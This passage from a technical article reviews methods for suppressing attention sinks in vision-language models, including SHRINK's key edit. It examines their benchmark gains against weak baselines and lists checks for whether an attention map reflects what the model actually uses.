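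$$\frac{\alpha_i'}{\alpha_j'} = e^{7}\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} \approx 1{,}097\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}$$

The main results use the best layer for each benchmark, which inflates the gains. A fairer test used layer 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, chosen in advance without using any answers. Accuracy rose from 44.0% to 54.6% on TextVQA and from 57.1% to 62.3% on GQA, but only from 72.7% to 73.1% on POPE, the object hallucination benchmark. A random region of the same size brought no improvement, so the choice of region matters.

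However, the starting scores are unusually low. *SinkPruner* lists the same unmodified VLM at 58.2% on TextVQA, 61.9% on GQA and 85.9% on POPE. Differences in prompts or scoring may explain part of the gap, but Song and Yoo's method may also be recovering performance that the test set-up lost. The gains also don't show that sinks caused the errors, because the method suppresses everything outside the chosen region. Song and Yoo acknowledge that it doesn't target individual sink tokens.

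### SHRINK and the text sink's key

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Token*, start from the text sink. Other tokens' keys also have a component along its key, positive or negative, and this affects how those tokens compete with one another. Their method, SHRINK, reduces this component in every key that the current token can attend to:

$$k_j' = k_j - \beta\,(k_j \cdot \hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

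Here $\hat{u}$ is the direction of the text sink's key and $\beta$ is the fraction removed. Zhang and colleagues edit only image keys that closely match the text sink, whereas SHRINK changes all visible keys, including the text sink's. SHRINK acts only while the model generates its answer, and only in heads that give at least 20% of their attention to either the image or the question.

The change in the relative attention of tokens *i* and *j* is

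$$\Delta \ln \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_i} = -\beta\,\frac{q \cdot \hat{u}}{\sqrt{d}}\,(k_j - k_i)\cdot \hat{u}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.3, the scaled query component is 2, and the keys of an image sink and an ordinary token have components of 3 and −1. The logarithm of the ratio of the sink's attention to the ordinary token's then falls by 2.4, which reduces the ratio to about an eleventh of its previous value. SHRINK should therefore weaken image sinks of the type Zhang and colleagues describe, though it doesn't target them specifically.

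Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 2.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.8 for Gemma-3-4B. The gains were largest on questions about spatial relations. On POPE, the first three models gained 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2 points, and Gemma lost 0.1.

The controls suggest that the direction matters. In a separate run on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, shrinking along the text sink's key gained 4.57 points, while shrinking along three random directions changed the score by between −0.24 and 0.40 points. On five of the benchmarks, editing every key gained 3.9 points for this VLM, compared with 2.4 points for editing only the text sink's key.

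The largest gain is over a weak baseline. Zhu and colleagues shrink LLaVA-OneVision's images to 384 by 384 pixels, make the model reason before answering, and count unfinished or ambiguous answers as wrong. It scores 38.1% on MMStar under these conditions, whereas Choi and colleagues measured 61.9%. Some of the gain could come from the model giving fewer unfinished or ambiguous answers. Counting those answers before and after would show whether it does.

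More attention to the image doesn't explain the gains either. SHRINK increased Gemma's attention to the image more than Qwen2.5-VL-3B's, but Gemma's accuracy improved less.

### Checks before trusting an attention map

Several of these experiments double as checks that a user can run on a single image:

1. Ask an unrelated question. Tokens that stay bright are probably sinks, although a prominent object can also stay bright. Zhang and colleagues compared the eight most-attended tokens under two prompts and found the least overlap in layers 18 to 21 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36.
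2. Look at layers and heads separately before averaging them.
3. Mark the tokens with outlying norms in the encoder and those whose keys match the text sink's. Each test can miss sinks that the other finds.
4. Multiply the attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors, to see which tokens add much to the output.
5. Replace the highlighted tokens with an average vector and see whether the answer changes more than it does for the same number of other tokens.

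Only the last check tests the answer itself. *Where To Look?* (2026) extends it to a whole image by measuring each encoder token's causal contribution and correlating that with the token's overlap with the object's bounding box. A low correlation means the tokens that contribute most aren't reliably on the object.

High attention doesn't show that a token has content, since copying the text sink's key to random image tokens was enough to turn them into sinks.

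It also doesn't show that the answer depends on the token, since the key edit removed the brightest spots from Qwen3-VL-8B's maps and left its answers almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also tried moving the sinks' attention to other image tokens, much as Visual Attention Redistribution does. Attention to the object in question rose by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy stayed the same.
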